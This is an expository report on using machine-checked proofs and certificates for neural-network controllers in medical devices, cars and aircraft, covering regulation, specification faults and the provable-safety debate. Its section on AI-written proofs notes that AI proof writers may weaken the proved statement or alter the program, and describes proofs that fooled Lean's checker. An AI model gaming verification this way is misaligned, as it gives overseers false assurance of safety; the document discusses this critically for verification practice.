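A safety case is a structured argument that a device is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks one main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, such as a test report, a clinical trial or a proof. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends safety cases in its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps. For learned components, the University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* accepts either testing or formal verification.

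The table sketches a safety case for the vancomycin device.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A concentration under 30 does not harm patients | Clinical studies |
| The patient model never underestimates the concentration | Measurements in similar patients |
| Any controller with the network property keeps the modelled concentration under 30 | Rocq proof |
| This network has the network property | Certificate accepted by a checker |
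| The device runs this network | Hash of the weights, checks on arithmetic and scaling |
| The sensor measures the concentration accurately | Laboratory tests |
| The doses are large enough to treat the infection | Clinical trial |

The certificate is evidence for only the fourth claim. The first six claims together support the conclusion that the device never overdoses a patient, and the seventh concerns whether the device helps. The second claim is false for a patient who clears the drug slowly, so the conclusion fails even though the certificate is valid.

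A certificate saves the reviewer work because a program can settle the fourth claim without anyone judging how the manufacturer trained the network. That leaves more time for the first two claims, where medical knowledge matters. NASA (2024) calls the evidence it lists for learned components in aircraft "relevant and necessary", which does not mean the evidence is sufficient.

### Pumps and dosing software in the United States

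A new pump or dosing program can reach the US market by three main routes. The manufacturer can show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale (a 510(k) submission), ask the FDA to classify a new type of device (De Novo), or, for the riskiest devices, apply for premarket approval with full evidence of safety and effectiveness.

The 510(k) route could suit a small insulin network that copies an algorithm from an already authorised device. A certificate that the network's dose never differs from the algorithm's by more than ε would be direct evidence of equivalence. The manufacturer would still need clinical evidence, because the federal rule for automated insulin controllers requires clinical data that represent the intended users.

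Federal rules also limit the error of glucose sensors used in these systems, but only for a set percentage of readings. For readings below 70 mg/dL, a study must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% are within 15 mg/dL of the true value and more than 98% are within 40 mg/dL. A closed-loop proof usually needs a limit that every reading meets. If it assumes an error of at most 40 mg/dL, nearly 2% of low readings from an authorised sensor could violate that assumption.

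Under the same rules, no sensor in the study may read below 70 when the true level is above 180. But a study covers only the sensors it tests, and Abbott's warning about falsely low readings concerned sensors already in use.

For software whose failure could kill or seriously injure someone, the FDA's 2023 guidance on device software recommends submitting unit and integration tests as well as tests of the whole system. In January 2025 the agency issued draft guidance on devices that contain AI. The draft recommends managing risks, data and the user interface over the product's whole life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The final version is on the FDA's B-list of planned guidance, which the agency completes as resources allow.

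FDA guidance is not binding, even when final, so a manufacturer can propose other evidence, including a proof, as long as the submission complies with the law.

### Updates authorised in advance

Retraining a network can change a device enough to require a new application. A predetermined change control plan avoids the need for a new application when the FDA has reviewed the changes in advance. The agency finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

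A predetermined change control plan has three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and installing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*). Brown and Szewczyk note that the FDA's guidance covers all three routes to market and explains which changes still need a new submission (*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

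Such a plan could require every retrained network to carry a certificate. This is an extrapolation from the guidance, but each part of a plan has an obvious use for one. For the vancomycin device, the plan might read as follows:

1. **Planned changes.** The manufacturer may replace the network's weights and constants. The five inputs, their ranges, the patient model and the limit of 30 stay the same.
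2. **Method.** The manufacturer retrains the network, runs a solver and ships the certificate with the new weights. The loader derives the statement to be proved, checks the certificate, and keeps the old network if the check fails.
3. **Impact.** The new network cannot break the proved limit under the model's assumptions, but it may give doses that are too small. The manufacturer therefore also tests it on patient data and sets a minimum score.

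The third part is essential, because a network that always recommends no drug would pass the loader's check.

The FDA would review the specification, the checker and the Rocq proof once. This would be a stronger safeguard than a test score alone, because the manufacturer chooses the test data and the agency does not see each covered update before installation. The final 2024 guidance also added a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals. Including a hash of the weights in each certificate would also support version control.

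The plan would not cover a change to the specification. If doctors decided that 25 was a safer limit, the manufacturer would need a new submission unless the original plan allowed a range of limits. Certificates for individual patients would be harder still. An insulin network that learns from its wearer ends up with different weights in every device, so someone would have to run a solver for every patient, probably on a server. The plan would also have to cover what happens when the solver runs out of time.

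### Medical devices and vehicles in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop treatment devices in class III, its highest risk class. A notified body, which is an independent organisation, must assess these devices before they go on sale. The regulation requires manufacturers to develop and verify software according to the state of the art, but it does not prescribe proof or any other method.

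The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. The manufacturer must then manage risks, keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight and show suitable accuracy and robustness. The Act also requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. A certificate gives a yes-or-no result for a whole range of inputs, so it could support a robustness claim but would not replace those tests.

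The Act has a counterpart to the FDA's change control plans. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider described in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications and need no new assessment. A manufacturer could describe the certificate check in that assessment too.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

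Vehicles and aircraft are on a separate list in the Act, and most of the high-risk duties do not apply to them directly. In a process called type approval, a national authority approves each type of vehicle against detailed technical regulations before the manufacturer can sell it. The Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle and aviation laws, and does not add a second assessment. Any requirement for a proof about a neural controller that steers a car would therefore have to come through type approval.

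### Three standards for road vehicles

Carmakers use international standards to show that they have dealt with hazards systematically. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. It grades them from A to D by severity, exposure and how easily the driver can stay in control. It recommends but does not require formal verification of software units at the two highest grades, C and D.

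A neural network can cause a crash without any malfunction. The lidar racing car, for example, crashed near shiny walls while its code and sensor were working as designed. ISO 21448 covers this type of hazard, which it attributes to insufficient specification or performance. Under the standard, a circumstance that sets off the hazard is a triggering condition, and manufacturers should look for such conditions, including ones they don't yet know about, and reduce their effects.

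ISO 21448 is most relevant to a certificate's assumptions about the environment. Anything that can push wind shift or sensor error past the crosswind proof's limits is a candidate triggering condition. The lidar proof relies on an unstated assumption that every ray returns, so a manufacturer following the standard would have to discover it by studying sensors and roads.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI in vehicles. (A PAS is a preliminary specification that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) It calls for an assurance argument, which is a safety case for one component, showing that the AI system meets its safety requirements. A certificate would fit there as evidence for a requirement precise enough to write as a formula, such as "keeps within 3 of the centre line" but not "recognises pedestrians".

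### Replacing tests with proofs in aircraft software

The aviation standard DO-178C requires developers to trace software to its requirements and to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. For the most critical software, the tests must run every statement and branch, and show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome. Code that no test reaches may perform an unintended function.

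Neither requirements tracing nor code coverage works for a trained network, according to a talk by Cofer (2023), an engineer at the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, titled *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. No individual weight corresponds to a requirement, and full coverage is too easy to reach. For instance, a single input that switches some of the vancomycin network's neurons on and others off runs every line of its short loops and takes both branches, and a network trained on the wrong data would reach the same coverage.

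Since 2011, when DO-333 added formal proof to DO-178C, aviation developers have been able to use a proof to meet some objectives that would otherwise need tests. In a presentation, Collins Aerospace (2019) said that proof can replace some tests, "but not all". Developers still have to test the program on the aircraft's hardware. They must also justify the proof method as sound, state its assumptions, and show that compilation preserves any property they proved only about the source code.

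DO-178C also requires developers to qualify any tool that replaces a required activity if nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it can be trusted, which would be difficult for a large neural network solver that changes every year. If a small checker verified a certificate for every answer the solver gave, the developer might have to qualify only the checker. This is perhaps the clearest benefit a certificate could have under existing rules, although DO-178C was not written with neural networks in mind.

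### A network that predicts when bearings will wear out

A concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets objectives for machine learning that tests alone cannot meet. As *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) summarises them, the applicant must give measurable bounds on how well the model generalises, verify it against a formal specification, and show that it is stable and robust across its whole operational design domain.

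From October 2021 to March 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace ran a project called ForMuLA to study whether formal methods could help. Their example was a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. The estimate is for maintenance staff on the ground, so the network controls nothing in flight.

Collins also supplied a public version of the problem to the solver competition. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the benchmark has three convolutional networks with ReLUs, trained on sensor readings from bearings as they degrade, and three kinds of property:

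- **Robustness:** the estimate stays close to its original value when between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%.
- **If-then:** the estimate lies in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of the concept paper's key objectives. It recommends no particular tool and says the tools need to handle larger problems. Collins Aerospace reports that the project also helped EASA clarify its stability objective, which was split into two. The first is that training on slightly different data should produce similar networks, and the second is that a trained network should give similar outputs for slightly different inputs. Only the second is a property of the network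 that a solver can prove.

The first two kinds of property are local, meaning that each covers only inputs near one recorded example. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replaced each global requirement with local ones at the test data points. They also ran simulations to look for counterexamples, which keeps the solver from trying to prove something false. They deferred the question of how closely the local properties approximate the global requirement.

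A robustness property that lets 16 inputs vary and fixes all the others covers only a small part of the input space. A thousand such proofs are much stronger evidence than a thousand tests, but they do not show stability across the whole operational design domain, which EASA wants for certification. The vancomycin property, by contrast, covers every permitted combination of its five inputs.

The properties to be certified may also be false. In *Robustness Verification*, Ducoffe (2024) describes a research network that predicts stresses in an aircraft from 216 loads. For about 45% of 1,000 test points, changing the loads by up to 5% could push a predicted stress outside its permitted range. A fast search for counterexamples found all of these failures, so the slower proof methods only had to confirm the remaining points. Training with added examples or with proved bounds made the networks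 more stable, but no certificate can be produced for points that still fail.

### Starting with simple networks

Cofer proposes starting with two kinds of software. The first is software whose failure would have only minor consequences, which regulators could treat as a black box and judge by requirements-based tests. The second is networks with a few numerical inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. He would allow these in even the most critical uses, provided the developer can rule out unintended behaviour by formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. He would leave networks that process camera images for later.

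Most of the controllers in the earlier sections belong to Cofer's second group. In a talk published by MathWorks, Collins also described a way to prove how accurate such a network is. The method divides the input space into regions and uses a solver to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. It then subdivides regions where needed.

With five inputs, cutting each range into 10 parts gives 100,000 regions, and cutting it into 20 gives 3.2 million, which a cluster of computers might handle. With the 216 loads in Ducoffe's example, cutting each range in half would give about 10<sup>65</sup> regions. The method also needs a reference that defines the right answer everywhere. For the ACAS Xu networks, that reference is the table they replace, and for an insulin network, it is the algorithm the network copies. The vancomycin network has no such reference.

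Attempts to prove a safety property can fail even for simple networks. Cofer reports that he, Liu and Osipychev used Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. In a related demonstration, Collins paired a neural planner with a backup planner and a monitor that switched between them, much like the Simplex design.

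### The aviation standard for machine learning

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation since 2019. In Cofer's outline of the draft, the developer first defines the operational design domain and the data, then verifies the trained model for generalisation, stability and robustness. The developer then implements the model by conventional methods and shows that the implementation keeps the verified properties. Showing this would require evidence about rounding, compressed weights and compilers.

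SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives June 2026 as the committee's target for publishing the standard. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development. The EUROCAE working group's page gives a target date of June 2027 for a separate document on reinforcement learning, including an analysis of what the standard lacks for it. Networks trained by trial and error, like those in the lidar racing car, may therefore have to wait longer for agreed guidance.

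The US Federal Aviation Administration has sponsored work on a less prescriptive approach. Paul, Prince and colleagues apply it to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. Instead of following a long list of objectives, the developer argues that the system has three "overarching properties":

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is what people actually want.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the definition says under foreseeable conditions.
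- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the definition doesn't require causes no unacceptable harm.

A certificate would be evidence of correctness. It could help show innocuity only if the specification ruled out every harmful output, because nobody can tell which weights a definition requires. It would not be evidence of intent, so to reject the vancomycin network that never treats anyone, a reviewer would have to find fault with the definition.

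## How specifications go wrong, and the dispute over what proofs can promise

A regulator who accepts a certificate also accepts the specification behind it. The best evidence on how specifications fail comes from conventional software, where engineers have had machine-checked proofs for longer and others have looked for what the proofs missed.

### Bugs in programs with proofs

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Each program stores copies of the same data on several servers and has to keep the copies consistent when machines crash or messages get lost.

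| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a build tool reported that any program had passed |
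| The verified protocols | 0 | |

They searched specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the study. In four unverified systems, one year of bug reports included 12 protocol bugs. The systems are too different to compare the totals fairly, but the proofs do seem to have worked for the parts they covered.

One of the 11 bugs in the first row was in code generated from the verified program itself. The code ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover memory use.

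Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the IronFleet fault by changing seven lines to disable the removal of duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap but did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not cover it. In an insulin pump, the same gap would allow one command to deliver two doses.

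Neither specification bug made the existing programs misbehave, because the programmers had written the missing function anyway. A verified component goes wrong only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the tools. A neural controller may have less of this protection. Vehicle, for example, generates both the training penalty and the solver's queries from one file, which keeps the two consistent. But if the file contains an error, the network can be trained to meet the wrong specification and then pass verification against it.

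### A wrong constant in a cryptographic library

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four were in the specifications and proofs.

One of the four is simple enough to check by hand. A step in a standard encryption method multiplies a whole number x by 3,329, divides by 2<sup>d</sup> and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor, 2<sup>d−1</sup>, before dividing and dropping the remainder. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is half of 3,329 and correct for the reverse operation. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 832 when the answer should be 0.

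The code was correct, so any attempt to prove that it matched the specification would have failed and exposed the error. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), the build system skipped that proof. By default, it also skipped the proof of a lemma that numbers up to 4,095 fit in a single bit, although the documentation listed the lemma's module as fully verified.

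Symbolic Software is Kobeissi's company and is in a bitter dispute with the libraries' developer, Cryspen. Symbolic Software also overstates its case a little, claiming that the two rounding formulas disagree on every input for five values of d, when for d = 11 they agree on about two-thirds of inputs.

On the day Symbolic Software published these findings, Cryspen's Bhargavan wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Bhargavan also narrows the disagreement by saying that bugs repeatedly turn up in unverified parts, and that developers twice found errors in the specifications of an older library, HACL*, during its nine years of use. Part of the dispute is whether code counts as verified when the build skips its proof. Proof-carrying code avoids that argument because the consumer runs the check instead of relying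 on the producer's documentation.

### Four kinds of specification fault

These cases and the earlier examples of neural controllers suggest four kinds of fault, each with a quick test.

| Fault | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| True for an empty reason | A Chapar test confirmed that a message read "Uploaded", then checked that the message was not empty | Can any controller break the property? |
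| Too weak | A network that never gives the drug passes | Does a useless or harmful controller pass? |
| About the wrong quantity | The crosswind proof keeps the car's centre on the road, not its wheels | Does a case worked by hand match the right answer? |
| Leaves out a hazard | The lidar model has no lost rays | For each way the device could hurt someone, which line rules it out? |

It is easy to accidentally write an empty property, one whose conditions no input can meet. Suppose a developer means to cover glucose readings below 70 or above 180 but types "and" instead of "or". No reading is both, so the solver finds no counterexample and every network passes, usually very quickly. The developer can catch this by running the solver on the input conditions alone. If no input meets them, the property is empty.

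The test for a missing hazard is much harder to carry out, because the list of hazards has to come from outside the specification.

### What each remedy can find

Hazard analysis produces that list. Engineers start from a harm, such as dangerously low glucose, and work back to its possible causes: a dose that is too large, a repeated command, a false sensor reading, or a meal the patient announced but did not eat. Each cause then needs a line in the specification, an environment assumption, or some protection outside the controller, but the analysis leaves out any cause that nobody thinks of.

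A second remedy is to write faulty controllers and check whether the specification rejects them. For the vancomycin device, the solver would reject a controller that always gives the largest first dose, whatever is already in the blood. It would pass a controller that doses patients correctly up to the age of 60 and gives older patients nothing, and the developer would learn that the specification does not require treatment.

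Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that automatically disables random pieces of IronFleet's code and reruns the verifier. Depending on the function, it needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average to remove the duplicate check without failing verification. They also tried proving facts about the specification alone, and proved that it allows a counter to reach any value after a single request to add one, which no user would want. Neither method reveals a problem outside the controller, such as a bad sensor, and a specification that rejects 50 faulty controllers may still accept another faulty one.

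Developers can test environment assumptions by simulation. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that duplicates and reorders messages and interrupts disk writes, as a real operating system may do. Together with their other tests, it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. For a medical device, developers could run the dosing rule on thousands of virtual patients from a more detailed model than the one in the proof, and count how often the concentration passes the limit. A simulation can't reveal a mistake that both models share, or an event that neither includes.

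Monitoring devices after sale can reveal causes of harm that nobody anticipated, but only after patients have been exposed to them. It is also slow to detect rare faults. If a fault occurs on one patient-day in 10,000, a manufacturer needs about 30,000 patient-days for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Monitoring can also miss harms that don't look like device faults. When an infection persists because the doses were too small, the hospital may blame the bacteria. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, warns that budget cuts and staff turnover often do the most damage to this kind of monitoring.

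### The proposals for provable safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that computers should run code only if it comes with a proof that it meets a safety specification. This is proof-carrying code on a much larger scale. Their main concern is very capable AI, but their proposals also cover physical machines such as drones and DNA synthesisers.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a more detailed scheme with three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The vancomycin proof is a small example. Its world model is the one-compartment body, its specification is the limit of 30, and its verifier is Marabou together with Rocq.

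Andrew Dickson replied in 2024 that such schemes cannot give strong guarantees about physical systems in the near term. He argues that a proof applies to symbols, and that the available models of bodies, roads and weather are rough approximations. Even a good model needs accurate data about starting conditions, which is often the most expensive part to obtain. A buyer also has to know that the machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring.

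Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave roughly 80% of it.

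Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection to the three-part scheme in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk about AI safety. He develops a widely used software testing library and likes formal methods, but says that a world model only moves the difficulty to showing that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend that time asking directly what could go wrong.

He is right that the difficulty does not disappear, but moving it can still help. A kidney specialist cannot judge 9,100 weights, but can see at once that an elimination rate of 3.5 is wrong for a particular patient. This helps only if someone with the right knowledge reads the model and the manufacturer changes it when they object.

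### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He replied that engineers can design machines to be easy to verify, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones. He also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter, and that engineers' models of fluids, structures and circuits are based on it.

Other participants doubted that the second argument helps. In practice, engineers choose an approximation for each problem, adjust it to measurements, and add generous safety margins for effects they cannot calculate. For example, a perfect theory of atoms does not provide the rate at which a patient eliminates vancomycin. Doctors have to estimate that rate from blood tests, and it may change next week.

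Designing for verification is the better argument, but it only partly applies to medical devices. Engineers can choose a pump with a simple processor, a fixed routine and a small network, but they can't reduce the complexity of the patient it treats.

Dickson's hardest examples also involve stronger guarantees than many devices need. He says that proving a DNA sequence can never harm anyone would require simulating a human body over several years. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was close to the limit. But Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest a narrower guarantee, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That requires a good list of those pathogens and a way to recognise them, but no simulation of a human body.

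A dosing device can be narrow in the same way. If doctors have already decided which drug concentrations are acceptable, the proof does not have to predict the patient's health. The proof can also use a deliberately pessimistic model of the patient, but this leads to smaller doses.

### A car that does not cause accidents

David Manheim chose self-driving cars to show that proofs can be useful in the physical world. His design has several layers:

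- a verified operating-system kernel, which rules out certain crashes and delays
- sensors with measured failure rates and built-in redundancy
- formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which cover matters such as following distance and right of way
- a small verified program that blocks any action by the neural network that would break those rules

The rules are meant to ensure that the car never *causes* an accident, but it may still be in one because no car can avoid every reckless driver.

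Critics noticed that Manheim had claimed more than this in his first version. He wrote that if everyone followed the rules, cars would "have" accidents only when their sensors were wrong. One critic listed other causes, including slippery roads, misread road layouts and pedestrians. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added conditions, including that no pedestrian jumps out where the car cannot avoid hitting them. Dietterich proposed calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from", and Manheim adopted the phrase in his title. Dietterich also suggested measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions.

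A simplified rule for following distance shows how much one assumption can matter. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the one behind takes one second to react. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared and the car ahead at no more than 8, the safe gap is

30 + 30²/(2 × 5) − 30²/(2 × 8) ≈ 64 metres

The three terms are the reaction distance, the rear car's braking distance and the front car's braking distance. If worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of about 124 metres. With a gap of 64 metres, it hits the stationary car ahead at about 19 metres per second, or 68 kilometres per hour, even though the network, the rule and the proof have not changed.

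Another participant doubted that the blocking program could work. He suggested that either it would forbid so much that the car could hardly drive, or nobody could prove that the permitted actions were safe. Manheim thought this was the hardest part of his design but not impossible. Existing run-time monitors offer some support for the critic's view, because they often reject safe actions as well as dangerous ones.

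Responsibility is a useful idea in specifications for cars because traffic law gives other road users duties. If another driver runs a red light, a car can meet its specification and still crash, and most people would accept that result. The idea does not carry over to medicine. A patient whose kidneys fail has broken no rule, so the specification for a dosing device cannot exclude that case as someone else's responsibility.

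### What a small network changes

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. This objection largely does not apply to compact controllers, because the networks in the earlier sections have thousands of weights and solvers have proved useful properties of several of them. His warning that real computers round their numbers still applies, although rounding error is easier to bound in a small network.

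Making the network smaller does not change the assumptions a proof depends on about the patient or the road. Whatever the network's size, the vancomycin theorem would need the same elimination rate, and the crosswind proof would need the same wind and sensor limits.

A narrow task helps more with the specification than a small network does. A controller with one output and five measured inputs has fewer ways to cause harm than a general-purpose robot, so a complete list of hazards is at least conceivable. But developers have to choose the inputs for medical reasons, because leaving out kidney function makes the patient model less trustworthy even though it makes the vancomycin network easier to verify.

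### When AI systems write the proofs

Omohundro expected AI to transform the field. In 2024 he cited experts who thought that by 2026 AI might prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but thought models and specifications were the larger obstacle. Results from 2026 mostly fit both views.

Proofs used to take a great deal of work. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a programmer who wrote part of a file decompressor in Lean and asked several language models to prove that it had four demanding properties. The models succeeded in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. This is one person's experience with a small program. The models also changed the program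 to make the proofs easier, so a device maker would have to confirm that the proved version is the one it ships.

In a larger project, ten AI agents wrote and verified a compression library called lean-zip. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break it with another AI agent and 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory faults in the library's own code, but it found one in the software that runs Lean programs. It also crashed the library's archive reader, about which nothing had been proved, with a 156-byte file that falsely listed its contents as enormous. As in 2017, the faults were in parts that the proofs did not cover.

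One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. This is too weak on its own, because a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both leave the data unchanged also satisfy it. Ensuring real compression takes further requirements, but the theorem can be proved without them.

For medical devices, faster proof writing would help most with the half that people now write by hand. The vancomycin proof, for example, uses a model that does not match how patients usually receive the drug. If a new proof takes hours instead of months, a developer can switch to a two-compartment model with slow infusion, and change it again when a doctor finds a mistake. Better proof writing does not solve the separate problem of how much computation the solver may need, in the worst case, to search through a network's ReLU cases.

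Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a large part of practical work in Lean as choosing abstractions, rewriting definitions and analysing requirements rather than proving. The easiest way to finish a difficult proof is to weaken the statement being proved, so a developer who leaves these jobs to the same AI system that writes the proof has to read the final statement closely.

The reliability of proof checkers also matters more when proofs are easy to produce. In July 2026, Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that a researcher had produced using AI. As *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains, the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that is supposed to reject invalid proofs. The developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean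 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could make the kernel accept any theorem. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had another, and a single proof could exploit both. Less than a week earlier, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had announced a fix for a different kernel bug, found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol.

A proof checker can also accept a false proof when its kernel has no bug. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a few lines of Lean that appear to prove a theorem whose full formal proof took 13 million lines. The trick uses a text operation that gives one result in Lean's logic and another when compiled. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and a reviewer who reads that list will notice the extra assumption that the compiler can be trusted.

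Necula and Lee designed their scheme for producers who might be hostile, so a checker for devices should withstand this kind of attack. A checker for Farkas certificates is less vulnerable than Lean because it only multiplies, adds and compares exact numbers. The proof about the patient or the car needs a full proof assistant, so it would be sensible to run two independent checkers on that proof and read the list of axioms it relies on.

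A manufacturer could use the same AI systems to look for flaws in the specification before anyone relies on it. It could ask one to write a thousand dosing rules that satisfy every formal requirement and still treat patients badly. A doctor would then have to judge the rules that meet the requirements and decide what the specification should have required.
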